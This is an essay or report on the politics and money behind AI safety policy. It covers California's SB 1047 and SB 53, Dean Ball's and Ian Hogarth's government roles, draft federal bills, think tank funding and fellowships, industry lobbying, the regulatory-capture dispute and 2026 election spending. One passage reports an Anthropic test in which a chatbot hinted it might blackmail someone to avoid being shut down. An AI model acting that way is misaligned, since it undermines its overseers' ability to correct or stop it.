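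In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, without considering whether they were used for something risky. He wrote that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

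Hardly any supporters of SB 1047 believed the reasons Newsom gave for vetoing it. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz pointed out that Newsom had worried weeks earlier about a chilling effect on the industry and was now complaining that the bill left small developers alone. Alexander, relying on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, blamed wealthy technology investors with ties to the governor. The only person Mowshowitz found who took even part of the veto message at face value was Ball, who believed that Newsom intended to regulate AI.

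Ball was right about that. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed another bill on frontier AI. Like the bill he had vetoed, the new law concentrated on the largest developers, so the sceptics were probably right that concern about small models was not his real reason for the veto.

The veto message also worried both writers. Newsom seemed to favour regulating particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medicine, instead of the most powerful models. Ball expected this to overwhelm ordinary businesses with paperwork. Mowshowitz agreed and added that it would not reduce the risk of extinction, because an AI that escaped human control would not follow rules on its permitted uses.

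### What changed in SB 53

After the veto, some of the bill's supporters talked about joining forces with unions and anti-misinformation campaigners to pass something much tougher. Ball urged them not to, and suggested splitting up the bill so that legislators could consider audits, whistleblower protection and transparency separately. He thought something sensible would come of any of them.

He then tried it himself on October 16, 2024, when he and Kokotajlo, who had disagreed about SB 1047, published a joint article in TIME, which the Foundation for American Innovation reposted as *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They called for AI companies to disclose dangerous new capabilities while models are still in development, publish the goals and rules they train models to follow, publish their reasons for thinking a model is safe, and let employees report problems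 without punishment. The partnership was unusual. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, said on the Lawfare podcast that SB 1047 had become a litmus test for belonging to the AI safety community.

Newsom meanwhile appointed a group of experts to advise him, led in part by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025, and Wiener used it to expand a modest new bill, SB 53. Two of the three groups that had sponsored SB 1047 also sponsored SB 53, and the Secure AI Project replaced the third, the Center for AI Safety's political arm.

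| | SB 1047, final version | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one |
| Duty to take reasonable care against disaster | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Normally within 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, but not for contractors |
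| Largest fines | 10% of a model's computing cost, or 30% for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |
| Result | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | Signed September 29, 2025 |

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. If a company writes a weak safety plan, publishes it and follows it, the state has little power to demand a better one. Advocates hope that journalists, rivals and the company's own staff will notice. Late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and lightened reporting duties for developers with revenue below $500 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Developers must still assess the risks of models they use only internally, but they send a confidential summary to the state's emergency office instead of publishing it.

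Ball supported the bill. By then he had left the White House, and he told Transformer, for its article *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, that he was about 75% confident Newsom would sign it. In an interview with Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that September, he explained that both AI and the proposal had changed, and that he had been impressed by new models that reason before they answer. Ball's general rule is that governments shouldn't regulate a technology before they understand it, since early rules are hard to undo. He makes an exception for measures he thinks would help in almost any future, such as transparency and whistleblower protection.

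Most of the documented influence on SB 53 came from the governor's experts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that it was amending the bill to include more of their recommendations, and Anthropic (2025) cited their work when it endorsed the bill on September 8. Ball and Kokotajlo had asked for much the same things eight months before the experts reported, but SB 1047 had already called for a published safety plan and whistleblower protection. Ball and Kokotajlo may have made a narrower law easier to support by showing that people on opposite sides of the SB 1047 fight could agree on it, though no official record credits them with that.

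### Dean Ball in the White House

Besides writing a newsletter, Ball worked at policy research organisations. According to the Alexander Hamilton Institute, whose board he sat on, he ran a programme on state and local government at the Hoover Institution before joining the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, in 2024. He was also a non-resident fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank that is well connected among Republicans.

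After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, Ball started a podcast with the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Their guest in Lee's *Jon Askonas on AI policy in the Trump era*, recorded that December, was a politics professor from the same think tank. He predicted that technology enthusiasts would have a lot of influence in the new White House. He said many Republican lawmakers had no strong view of what to do about AI and would listen. He also said that mentioning existential risk in Washington was a poor way to persuade anyone.

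Four months later Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as an adviser on AI. His views fit the politics of the time better than those of most people who take advanced AI seriously. He puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90%, but he worries less about AI escaping control than about a few companies becoming too powerful, or about bad regulation adding to their power.

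Ball was the lead writer of the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. It recommended more than 90 actions for federal agencies. Most were about building data centres faster, removing regulations and selling American AI abroad. It also encouraged open models and proposed steering some federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws. Readers worried about catastrophe found more in it than they had expected, including research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and government testing of advanced models for national security risks.

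Ball told Wiblin that he didn't ask AI models to write the plan, but he did ask them to list every legal power the government had on a given subject, which they were good at. He also worked on rules for companies that make DNA to order, which are supposed to check that nobody is ordering the parts of a dangerous virus. If they screen only sequences longer than 50 units, a criminal can order pieces of 49 units from several companies and join them. Ball's answer was to add other safeguards, such as monitoring for outbreaks and making vaccines faster, and to accept that no single one will catch everybody.

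Ball reached the third of the five degrees, since he wrote official text. It is much harder to tell which policies were his. He told Wiblin that he got into AI policy to defend open models, which he thought would stop a few companies from gaining too much power. The plan supports open models, but Vice President Vance had supported them well before Ball arrived. A staff writer can choose the details and sometimes slip in a priority of his own, but he works within what his bosses already want. Ball described his task as giving some substance to an agenda that was already pro-AI.

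He left in August 2025, after about four months, and joined the Foundation for American Innovation full time, free to speak for himself again. While he was in office, the Carnegie Endowment had published a paper he wrote earlier with the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, with a note that it did not represent government policy. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argued that the law should cover large AI developers as companies, instead of particular models or uses.

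Ball prefers a test based on how much a company spends on research and development. Companies can deduct this spending from their taxes, so they track it carefully and are more tempted to exaggerate it than to hide it. A threshold based on computing power is easier to get around, because a company can train a model to just below the limit and improve it by other means. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 includes a research and development spending test alongside its computing threshold.

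### Ian Hogarth and the British taskforce

Ian Hogarth's route into government looks even more direct. Hogarth, a British technology investor, published the essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" in the Financial Times in April 2023. He argued that a few companies were racing, with little oversight, towards a technology they didn't understand, and admitted he had invested in some of them. In June the British government made him chair of its new Foundation Model Taskforce.

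The government announced the taskforce in March, before the essay came out, so the essay's publication did not lead to its creation. In April the government promised £100 million to start the taskforce. At that stage ministers talked mainly about building up British AI and helping industry use it. The essay may well have helped Hogarth get the job, but he was already known in the field as an investor and co-author of a widely read annual report on AI.

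Hogarth probably made more difference to what the taskforce did. Under him, it concentrated on testing advanced models for dangerous abilities and recruited researchers from the leading AI companies. In November 2023 it became the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Hogarth was not solely responsible for the change of direction, because Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had become interested in extreme risks that summer and was planning an international summit on them.

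Hogarth's job, unlike Ball's, gave him a budget and the power to hire. Once the White House published its plan, carrying it out was left to other officials, who could ignore the parts they disliked. Hogarth's staff could keep testing models even if people forgot his essay.

### Drafts waiting for a politician

In 2026 Anton Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie, told ChinaTalk that American politicians in both parties didn't yet know what specific AI policies to ask for. He expected that to change after the midterm elections, when they would feel they had to act before facing voters again. Anyone with finished legal text would then have an advantage, and writers and groups worried about extinction have produced several drafts.

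The Center for AI Policy, Thomas Larsen's former group, published its Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in 2024. The bill would create a federal agency to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are, license the most capable ones, and halt projects in an emergency. Companies could keep building more powerful AI if they convinced the agency that it was safe.

MIRI's draft treaty is much stricter. It accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody currently knows how to build superhuman AI without it killing everyone. If they are right, a licensing agency would have no safe superhuman AI to approve. Under the treaty, governments would move large collections of AI chips into places that inspectors can monitor, and ban training above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in SB 1047. They would also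 restrict research into more efficient training, which could eventually let somebody build the same dangerous system with fewer chips.

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, also has a draft. All these groups have to balance ambition against the chance of success. Congress could pass a licensing law alone, but the law would fail if the agency lacked the skill or courage to refuse a rich company. The treaty wouldn't depend on judging each model correctly, but it would need the agreement of every country capable of building superhuman AI, above all the United States and China.

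The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 combines parts of both approaches. It would create a new federal agency, as the Center for AI Policy proposed, but the agency's job would be to ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares want. These similarities don't show that the bill's drafters borrowed from either source. Many people have called for a pause or a ban since 2023, and Sanders had his own reasons to distrust AI companies. Establishing a link would require matching passages or an account from the staff who wrote the bill.

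ethanelasky (2026), in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, lists six other federal proposals and considers the Sanders-Casar bill the only one that is much more ambitious than the rest. The writer, who works in AI safety, had just been to a conference in Washington and thought Congress might pass a bipartisan AI safety bill in its next session. Few voters follow these bills closely and the parties haven't taken fixed positions, so the final wording was still open.

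### Who would be allowed to test AI models

Some of that wording could keep the best-known safety testers out of official work. Several proposals would have the government license private organisations to check AI companies' models and safety practices. Ball likes the general idea, which he compares to bank supervision. People involved in drafting told ethanelasky about conditions that these organisations might have to meet:

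- They must be for-profit.
- They can't hire anyone who has recently left a leading AI company, even someone who owns no shares in it.
- They can't take money from funders with ties to an AI company.

The first condition would exclude METR, the nonprofit whose measurements Kokotajlo's team relies on. The third could exclude any group that takes money from Coefficient Giving, because Coefficient's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. ethanelasky also says some of the conditions might affect Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

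The conditions could disqualify many of the few people who know how to test the most advanced models, because they learned at AI companies or work for groups that AI-safety donors support. Each condition sounds reasonable on its own, since the aim is to exclude inspectors who used to work for the company under inspection or whose donors profit from it. But disqualifying so many skilled testers would leave the work to firms with less experience and possibly a stronger interest in keeping customers happy. AI companies could then pick a weaker tester and truthfully say that the government had approved it.

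This evidence is second-hand, because ethanelasky heard about the conditions in conversation, under rules that prevented naming the speakers, and had no drafts to show. The wording may already have changed. Still, the example shows how much can depend on a phrase that no newsletter reader would notice. A writer could spend years convincing Congress that outside experts should inspect AI companies, and the resulting law could still exclude the experts the writer had in mind.

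### More research or more lobbying

In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy argued in a series of online posts that too few people were present when staff wrote these clauses. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on AI governance in the United States and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

The count is rough. He took it from websites and LinkedIn profiles, sorted people into groups quickly, and did not publish the list. He left out his own ten employees because he expected them to lose their jobs soon. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. He also left out dozens of researchers in Britain whose work is relevant to American policy, and including them would raise it.

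He argued mostly that the value of research depends on how many people put it to use. A surveyor is very useful to a thousand builders but almost useless to two, who would get more houses built if the surveyor helped with construction. Similarly, a paper on AI governance helps only if someone turns it into a proposal, someone else takes the proposal to Congress, and a politician acts on it. With so few people doing these later jobs, most papers never affect policy. He thought perhaps 10% to 20% of people in the field should be drafting laws and most of the rest should be talking to politicians.

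He had also seen how little some of them knew. In December 2024 he met with at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. The following spring, the director of one member's district office asked him for something explaining what a data centre was, which would take no new research to write.

People who favour more research respond that they doubt anyone yet knows which policies would reliably help, and that a movement that lobbies hard for the wrong law may be stuck with it. They also think the field hasn't learned to lobby well and has too few experienced politicians to lead a large campaign. Even people who want more meetings with officials concede that a lobbyist must understand the subject deeply to answer an aide who asks why engineers can't simply program an AI to have good goals. The man who made the count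 also had an interest in the answer, since he had opened the series by asking for donations to his own lobbying group.

ethanelasky suggests a cheaper remedy than retraining researchers as lobbyists. Someone who already works on AI safety can find the aide who handles technology for their own representative, send a memo of up to three pages, and ask for a meeting, all in several hours. Aides pay more attention to constituents, and ethanelasky found that many of them want to know more about AI but aren't sure whom to trust.

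California's experience gives some support to both sides. SB 1047 failed despite strong public support and lobbying by three organisations. SB 53 passed after a group of academics wrote a long report, but that report had two advantages that most papers on AI governance lack. The governor had asked for it, and lobbying groups were there to press for a bill based on it.

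## Who pays for the think tanks, fellowships and campaigns

An argument is usually forgotten in Washington unless someone is paid to keep making it. A Senate aide who reads a striking essay about AI in March may not remember it when a bill arrives in October. A think tank can send the aide a memo, answer questions over the summer and then propose an amendment to the bill. Balsa Research does this kind of work mostly with donations from one blog's readers, but the organisations that work on AI risk rely far more on a few very rich donors.

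The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good. Many of the movement's members came to see advanced AI as one of the world's most serious dangers.

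### The think tanks of 2023

In October 2023 Politico and Semafor each investigated where this money was going. Matsakis (2023), in Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models. Some of it reached Washington through Rethink Priorities, a think tank linked to effective altruism, which received $2.7 million for research on AI governance and funded a new Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A source told Matsakis that the institute was coordinating with the Center for a New American Security, an established think tank that Open Philanthropy had also funded. Open Philanthropy had also given money to the Center for AI Safety, which had just registered its first federal lobbyist.

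One donor had helped pay for all three organisations, but an official who met people from them would have had to look up the grants to learn this. Otherwise, the official could easily have thought that three unconnected groups had come to the same view. The groups may have reached that view independently, since donors tend to pick groups that already agree with them.

Not every group Matsakis found relied on Moskovitz's money. Eric Gastfriend, an entrepreneur, said he was paying for Americans for Responsible Innovation himself. Daniel Colson's Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance, and had met two dozen lawmakers within three months of launching. Both men had once helped organise student groups for effective altruists. Colson had recently tried to distance himself from the movement, which was in trouble after one of its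 biggest donors, Sam Bankman-Fried, was arrested for fraud. Matsakis thought the groups shared a way of thinking even where they disagreed about specifics.

The most recent totals come from a hostile source, *The $43 Billion Machine* by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. It puts Coefficient Giving's grants so far at $3.9 billion, but that figure covers all of the funder's causes, including global health and farm animals, so it doesn't show how much goes to AI. Donors have given only $5.9 billion of the $43 billion and promised the rest. Tens of billions of the promised money would come from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The group also counts political gifts by Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings, who gave heavily to Democrats long before AI was an election issue.

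### Congressional aides with outside salaries

Open Philanthropy also paid for people to work inside the government. Its grant record, Open Philanthropy (2022), lists $2,869,940 for that year's cohort of a technology policy fellowship. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that started with this money, now runs the programme. It trains people who know about AI or biotechnology and helps them find one- or two-year posts, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Some go to think tanks, and others to Senate offices, congressional committees or federal departments. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of such fellows in government.

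A congressional office therefore gets a specialist without paying for one. Few offices would turn that down, because few of their permanent staff know anything about AI.

Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows. Lazzaro (2023) summarised where they worked in Fortune's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had chosen Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to help him lead on AI legislation, and each of the three senators had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to license AI developers, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and on two committees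 involved in writing AI rules.

Many of Politico's sources called this a conflict of interest, because the funder had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and the fellows were helping to write rules for both. Some critics feared that the fellows would direct Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, argued that licences would entrench the firms that already dominated, because only a few companies could cope with a licensing system. The conservative magazine The New American repeated her argument from Politico's report.

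Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, answered that Horizon was a separate organisation. He said its founders had first worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. He denied that the funder had a say in choosing, training or placing them. The Washington Examiner article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* nevertheless described Horizon's links to effective altruism as deep, and pointed to the seed money from Open Philanthropy.

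Open Philanthropy had published the exact amount of the grant, so Lazzaro went too far in calling the influence covert. But a voter or lobbyist who dealt with one of these aides probably wouldn't have known who paid the aide's salary.

Levine's answer leaves out self-selection. A donor that fears AI catastrophe doesn't need to give fellows orders, because many of the people who apply for its fellowships in AI and biosecurity will already be worried about both. An office that had no AI specialist before the fellow arrived will then tend to learn from the fellow which problems matter. It is unclear how much this affects the senator. Todd Young, one of the three senators with a fellow, was not asking for emergency measures in 2024, whatever his fellow had advised. He told Politico that as people learned more about AI models, they became more comfortable that the government's existing measures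 were broadly appropriate.

The programme has grown since then. Horizon claimed in its review of 2025, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, that its programmes had moved more than 150 people into emerging technology policy in three years. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertised places for 2027 to the university's students, with applications due in August. Many fellows will presumably stay in Washington when their terms end, so a grant's effect can last longer than the salary it paid for.

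Journalists are still finding older cases. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) concerns Jason Matheny, who held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. He and staff he brought in had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and the staff later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. The documents establish these ties, but the dates make a plan to help Anthropic less likely, because the company was founded in 2021 and sold nothing to the public while Matheny was hiring.

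### Industry catches up

A critic quoted in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* described the money behind AI policy fellows and staff as "overwhelmingly lopsided" in favour of groups linked to effective altruism. This reasonably described fellowships in 2023, but it was never true of lobbying, and by 2024 Politico was reporting that industry lobbyists had gained ground.

Politico described a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta that also involved Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They told lawmakers that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Representative Ted Lieu, who had said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out, now wanted to hear exactly what harm a law would prevent. Representative Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House task force on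 AI, called licensing the wrong path after months of conversations with IBM and its allies. He said his colleagues had become more realistic and no longer expected an army of evil robots.

The lobbying probably helped reassure these politicians, but they had other reasons to worry less. GPT-4 had been on sale for a year without causing a catastrophe. Lieu had also asked a fair question, and the people who had warned him about frontier models in general terms had evidently not answered it to his satisfaction.

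Industry's lobbying advantage has since grown much larger. AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Sludge (2026), a news site that covers money in politics, found that one in four lobbyists now works on AI. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic still spend much less than Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft, though both have been hiring outside firms. Axios adds that Sam Altman had come to Washington a few years earlier to support broad regulation, which OpenAI was now trying to avoid.

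Access matters as much as spending. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) cites current and former aides who say that senior White House officials regularly call a16z before any other outsider about decisions affecting technology companies' AI plans. They call Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist. None of the think tanks in Semafor's investigation has had a similar relationship with the Trump administration.

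The totals are not directly comparable. Open Philanthropy's $330 million covered several years and included technical research that was not directed at politicians. The $130 million covered one year, and companies spent some of it seeking government contracts or data centre permits rather than opposing safety rules.

### Paying for articles and videos

Donors who want the public to hear about AI risk have paid journalists too. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places early-career reporters in newsrooms, and its supporters include funders of AI safety work. A newsroom gets an extra reporter much as a Senate office gets an extra aide. The Washington Examiner objected to such arrangements in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. It listed some of the resulting work, including a favourable review of a book about AI companies risking human destruction, but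 also an article about ChatGPT and the end of learning, which isn't about extinction.

Tarbell also publishes Transformer, which has produced much of the reporting on AI election money. When Transformer investigated Build American AI, an industry-backed nonprofit, the group's director, Nathan Leamer, replied that Transformer's staff and funders were on "an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI". Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* includes his statement and links to a full list of Transformer's donors. Those donors are relevant to judging its reporting, but readers can check its election figures against federal records.

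In 2025 and 2026 some groups began paying people who already had a large audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that all the videos on the campaign group ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total during that period. One video ControlAI paid another channel to make drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that it sponsored drew 1.8 million.

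The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and says on its application form that it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, supports experienced creators on condition that 60% of what they make in those weeks is about AI's effects on society, though they can choose to cover unemployment instead of extinction.

Watching a video is free and a view may last only a few seconds, so these figures show little more than that sponsorship can buy attention. Even the presenter may be unconvinced. Hank Green, who made the sponsored *SciShow* episode, takes the argument seriously but said he leaned towards thinking it silly that AI would kill us.

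Online audiences also reward alarm. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot hinted that it might blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it. He then found a detail deeper in Anthropic's paper, changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, and got 10 million views. The detail was real, but viewers who saw only the title would have learned little about the laboratory test. Writers such as Mowshowitz, whose readers will follow a bill clause by clause, have much less reason to choose titles this way.

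### The charges of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the best-known attack on this funding. He accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation, which he said was hurting start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark of Anthropic called the attack perplexing because the company agreed with the administration on many things.

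A month later Sacks widened the charge to what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, explains that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes *AI Panic*. She estimated that Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Bankman-Fried had together put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI, and she called the result a top-down movement. Sacks argued that this money had turned Americans against AI, and pointed to a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

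The poll is weak evidence for that. Ipsos had found almost the same gap, 78% to 35%, in a survey it published in January 2022, before ChatGPT and the paid videos. The Seismic Foundation, which itself works on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships. If donors spent $1 billion trying to frighten Americans about extinction, they achieved little for the money. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, similarly told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work on AI's risks and believes technology has greatly improved human life.

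The attacks multiplied in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned of human extinction. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported Sacks's suggestion that the resignation was "orchestrated". Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, made a milder claim. He thought Coxon's fears were heartfelt, but wrote that Coxon had feared AI catastrophe long before he joined an AI company and that an organised network had helped him choose the timing. Even if all of that is true, planning the publicity doesn't make the warning false. Goertzel also has an interest of his own, since he has spent decades trying to build human-level AI and runs a project that competes with the big companies.

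On September 17 the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026). Its charge is partly right about the money. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic and are two of the biggest donors to AI safety. But Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 asked every AI company, including Anthropic, to stop training more powerful models. He probably would not have paid for that if he wanted only to raise the value of Anthropic shares.

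*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the Foundation for Freedom Online, makes the broadest charge. The foundation campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, and its founder, Mike Benz, served in Trump's first administration. It says that AI companies commission safety tests, safety groups publicise alarming results, donors pay journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear gives the testers more power. It warns that the people defining the danger would gain official authority to judge it, just as disinformation experts once gained influence over social media.

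Some parts of this account are well documented, including the journalism grants and the investors who also fund safety groups, but others rely on association. The foundation objects that the head of METR favours open borders, and that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. Neither fact helps in judging METR's measurements. METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up programmers is also far below the one from Anthropic's own staff, which would be odd if METR existed to make AI look frightening.

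The worry about referees is more serious because a small group of people with the same donors and similar beliefs could end up deciding which models are safe to release, and voters couldn't remove them. Safety advocates who want the government to license private testers still have to say who would choose the testers and who could overrule them. So far Congress seems to be leaning the other way, judging by the draft conditions that would exclude METR.

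By late September the dispute had become a campaign against Dario Amodei. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported on an effort to make him the face of AI "doomerism".

### The reply that industry is doing the same

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, turned the accusation on critics of AI safety. Using AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 posts from X and identified dozens of accounts attacking AI safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine rose sharply just after Coxon's resignation.

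Johnston found that many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, a16z or industry-backed political groups such as Leading the Future. He admits that safety groups are also well funded and trying hard to spread their message, and that some of the busiest critics had no known links to industry.

His method can't show how much of the backlash came from industry. He picked the accounts because they were pushing this message, so they aren't a sample of everyone who disagrees with AI safety advocates. A coordinated campaign would make all nine attacks rise at once, but so would many people reacting to the same astonishing news. Support for AI safety also surged in those weeks, and would look coordinated by the same standard.

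Employment records are better evidence of organisation. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that Build American AI's legal president and one of a16z's AI lobbyists had both been executives at Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy.

Johnston isn't neutral either. He runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that criticises AI companies, particularly OpenAI, and OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025. His article appeared in Model Republic, a newsletter that takes the same side. Sacks is a technology investor, and by 2026 he had left his White House post and started an AI super PAC.

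Almost everyone who has traced the money in this dispute wants one side to win, which is a reason to check their figures. Most of the figures hold up, but the inferences drawn from them are much less reliable. As Adelstein told Roytburg, the fact that some wealthy people think a risk is serious is no argument against it.

### Does the regulatory-capture argument hold?

Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks was still alleging regulatory capture in August 2026. The charge deserves to be taken seriously because established companies in many industries have used safety rules to keep out competitors.

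Such rules work by imposing costs that don't depend on a company's size. Suppose every AI developer needed a licence that cost $10 million a year in lawyers and testing. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company making $10 billion a year but 50% for a start-up making $20 million, so the large company might gladly pay to have the rule.

Sacks is right about Anthropic only if the company wants rules, those rules would hurt its rivals more than they hurt Anthropic, and it has enough influence to get them. For the charge to apply to independent writers and think tanks, their warnings would also have to serve that plan, whether or not they knew it.

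Anthropic wants rules. It has published its own proposals, supported California's SB 53 and given money to a nonprofit that campaigns for safety laws. It also got many of the changes it requested to SB 1047. Raji's point about licences was sound when Congress was discussing them in 2023.

The second condition fits poorly here, because Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 would cover only developers with very large AI revenues or research budgets. The start-up in the example would pay nothing. SB 53 also puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers. Laws like these mostly burden Anthropic and companies of similar size. Capture could still happen, since a later legislature could lower the thresholds, and Dean Ball has warned that new regulators tend to expand.

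Anthropic's influence over the federal government looks weak too. According to the Bull Moose Project, which considers the company dangerous, Trump has blacklisted Anthropic from all federal agencies, his defence secretary has declared it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic has sued. The administration also forced it to withdraw two models temporarily in June 2026. If capture means that officials follow the lead of the industry they oversee, the White House's habit of calling a16z first is a better example.

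Yudkowsky began warning about AI nearly two decades before Anthropic was founded in 2021, and Open Philanthropy was making grants on the subject years before then. Many of the measures the writers want would badly damage Anthropic's business. MIRI's draft treaty would ban the company from training new frontier models, and Kokotajlo has asked the Senate to move much of the company's computing power away from AI research.

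A more modest version of the charge is harder to dismiss. If Anthropic's founders keep their pledges, much of the future money for AI safety will come from Anthropic shares. A think tank that hopes for some of that money has a reason to avoid proposals that would make the shares worthless, even if nobody asks it to. Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that safety advocates aren't raising the alarm to help AI companies, but he saw "a real risk" of many of them being "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them. If he is right, donors' money would be making policy proposals milder, which is the opposite of the effect Sacks describes.

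### Election money in 2026

Donors on both sides began spending on elections in the 2026 midterms. In February Sludge reported that Leading the Future, the main industry network, claimed to have $125 million. Meta had set aside $65 million for its own groups, and Anthropic had put in $20 million. By November Anthropic's total had reached $40 million, according to Gage.

Anthropic gave that money to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that calls for AI safeguards and supports candidates of both parties through super PACs. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported a personal gift from Amodei in July. The next day, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) covered the group's plan to win over Republicans.

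Public First Action wants AI companies to be transparent but doesn't name some of its own donors. Anthropic had barred the group from using the company's first $20 million to influence federal elections, but the group passed $5.5 million to super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* concluded that at least that much must have come from other donors. A super PAC has to name its donors, but when a 501(c)(4) gives to one, the public sees only the nonprofit's name. Leading the Future disclosed all the donors to its super PAC, though it also funds Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors.

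A publication supported by AI safety donors criticised a group on its own side for secrecy and credited the industry's group with openness. According to Obsolete, OpenAI says it has no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future and has given it nothing. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the network's largest donors.

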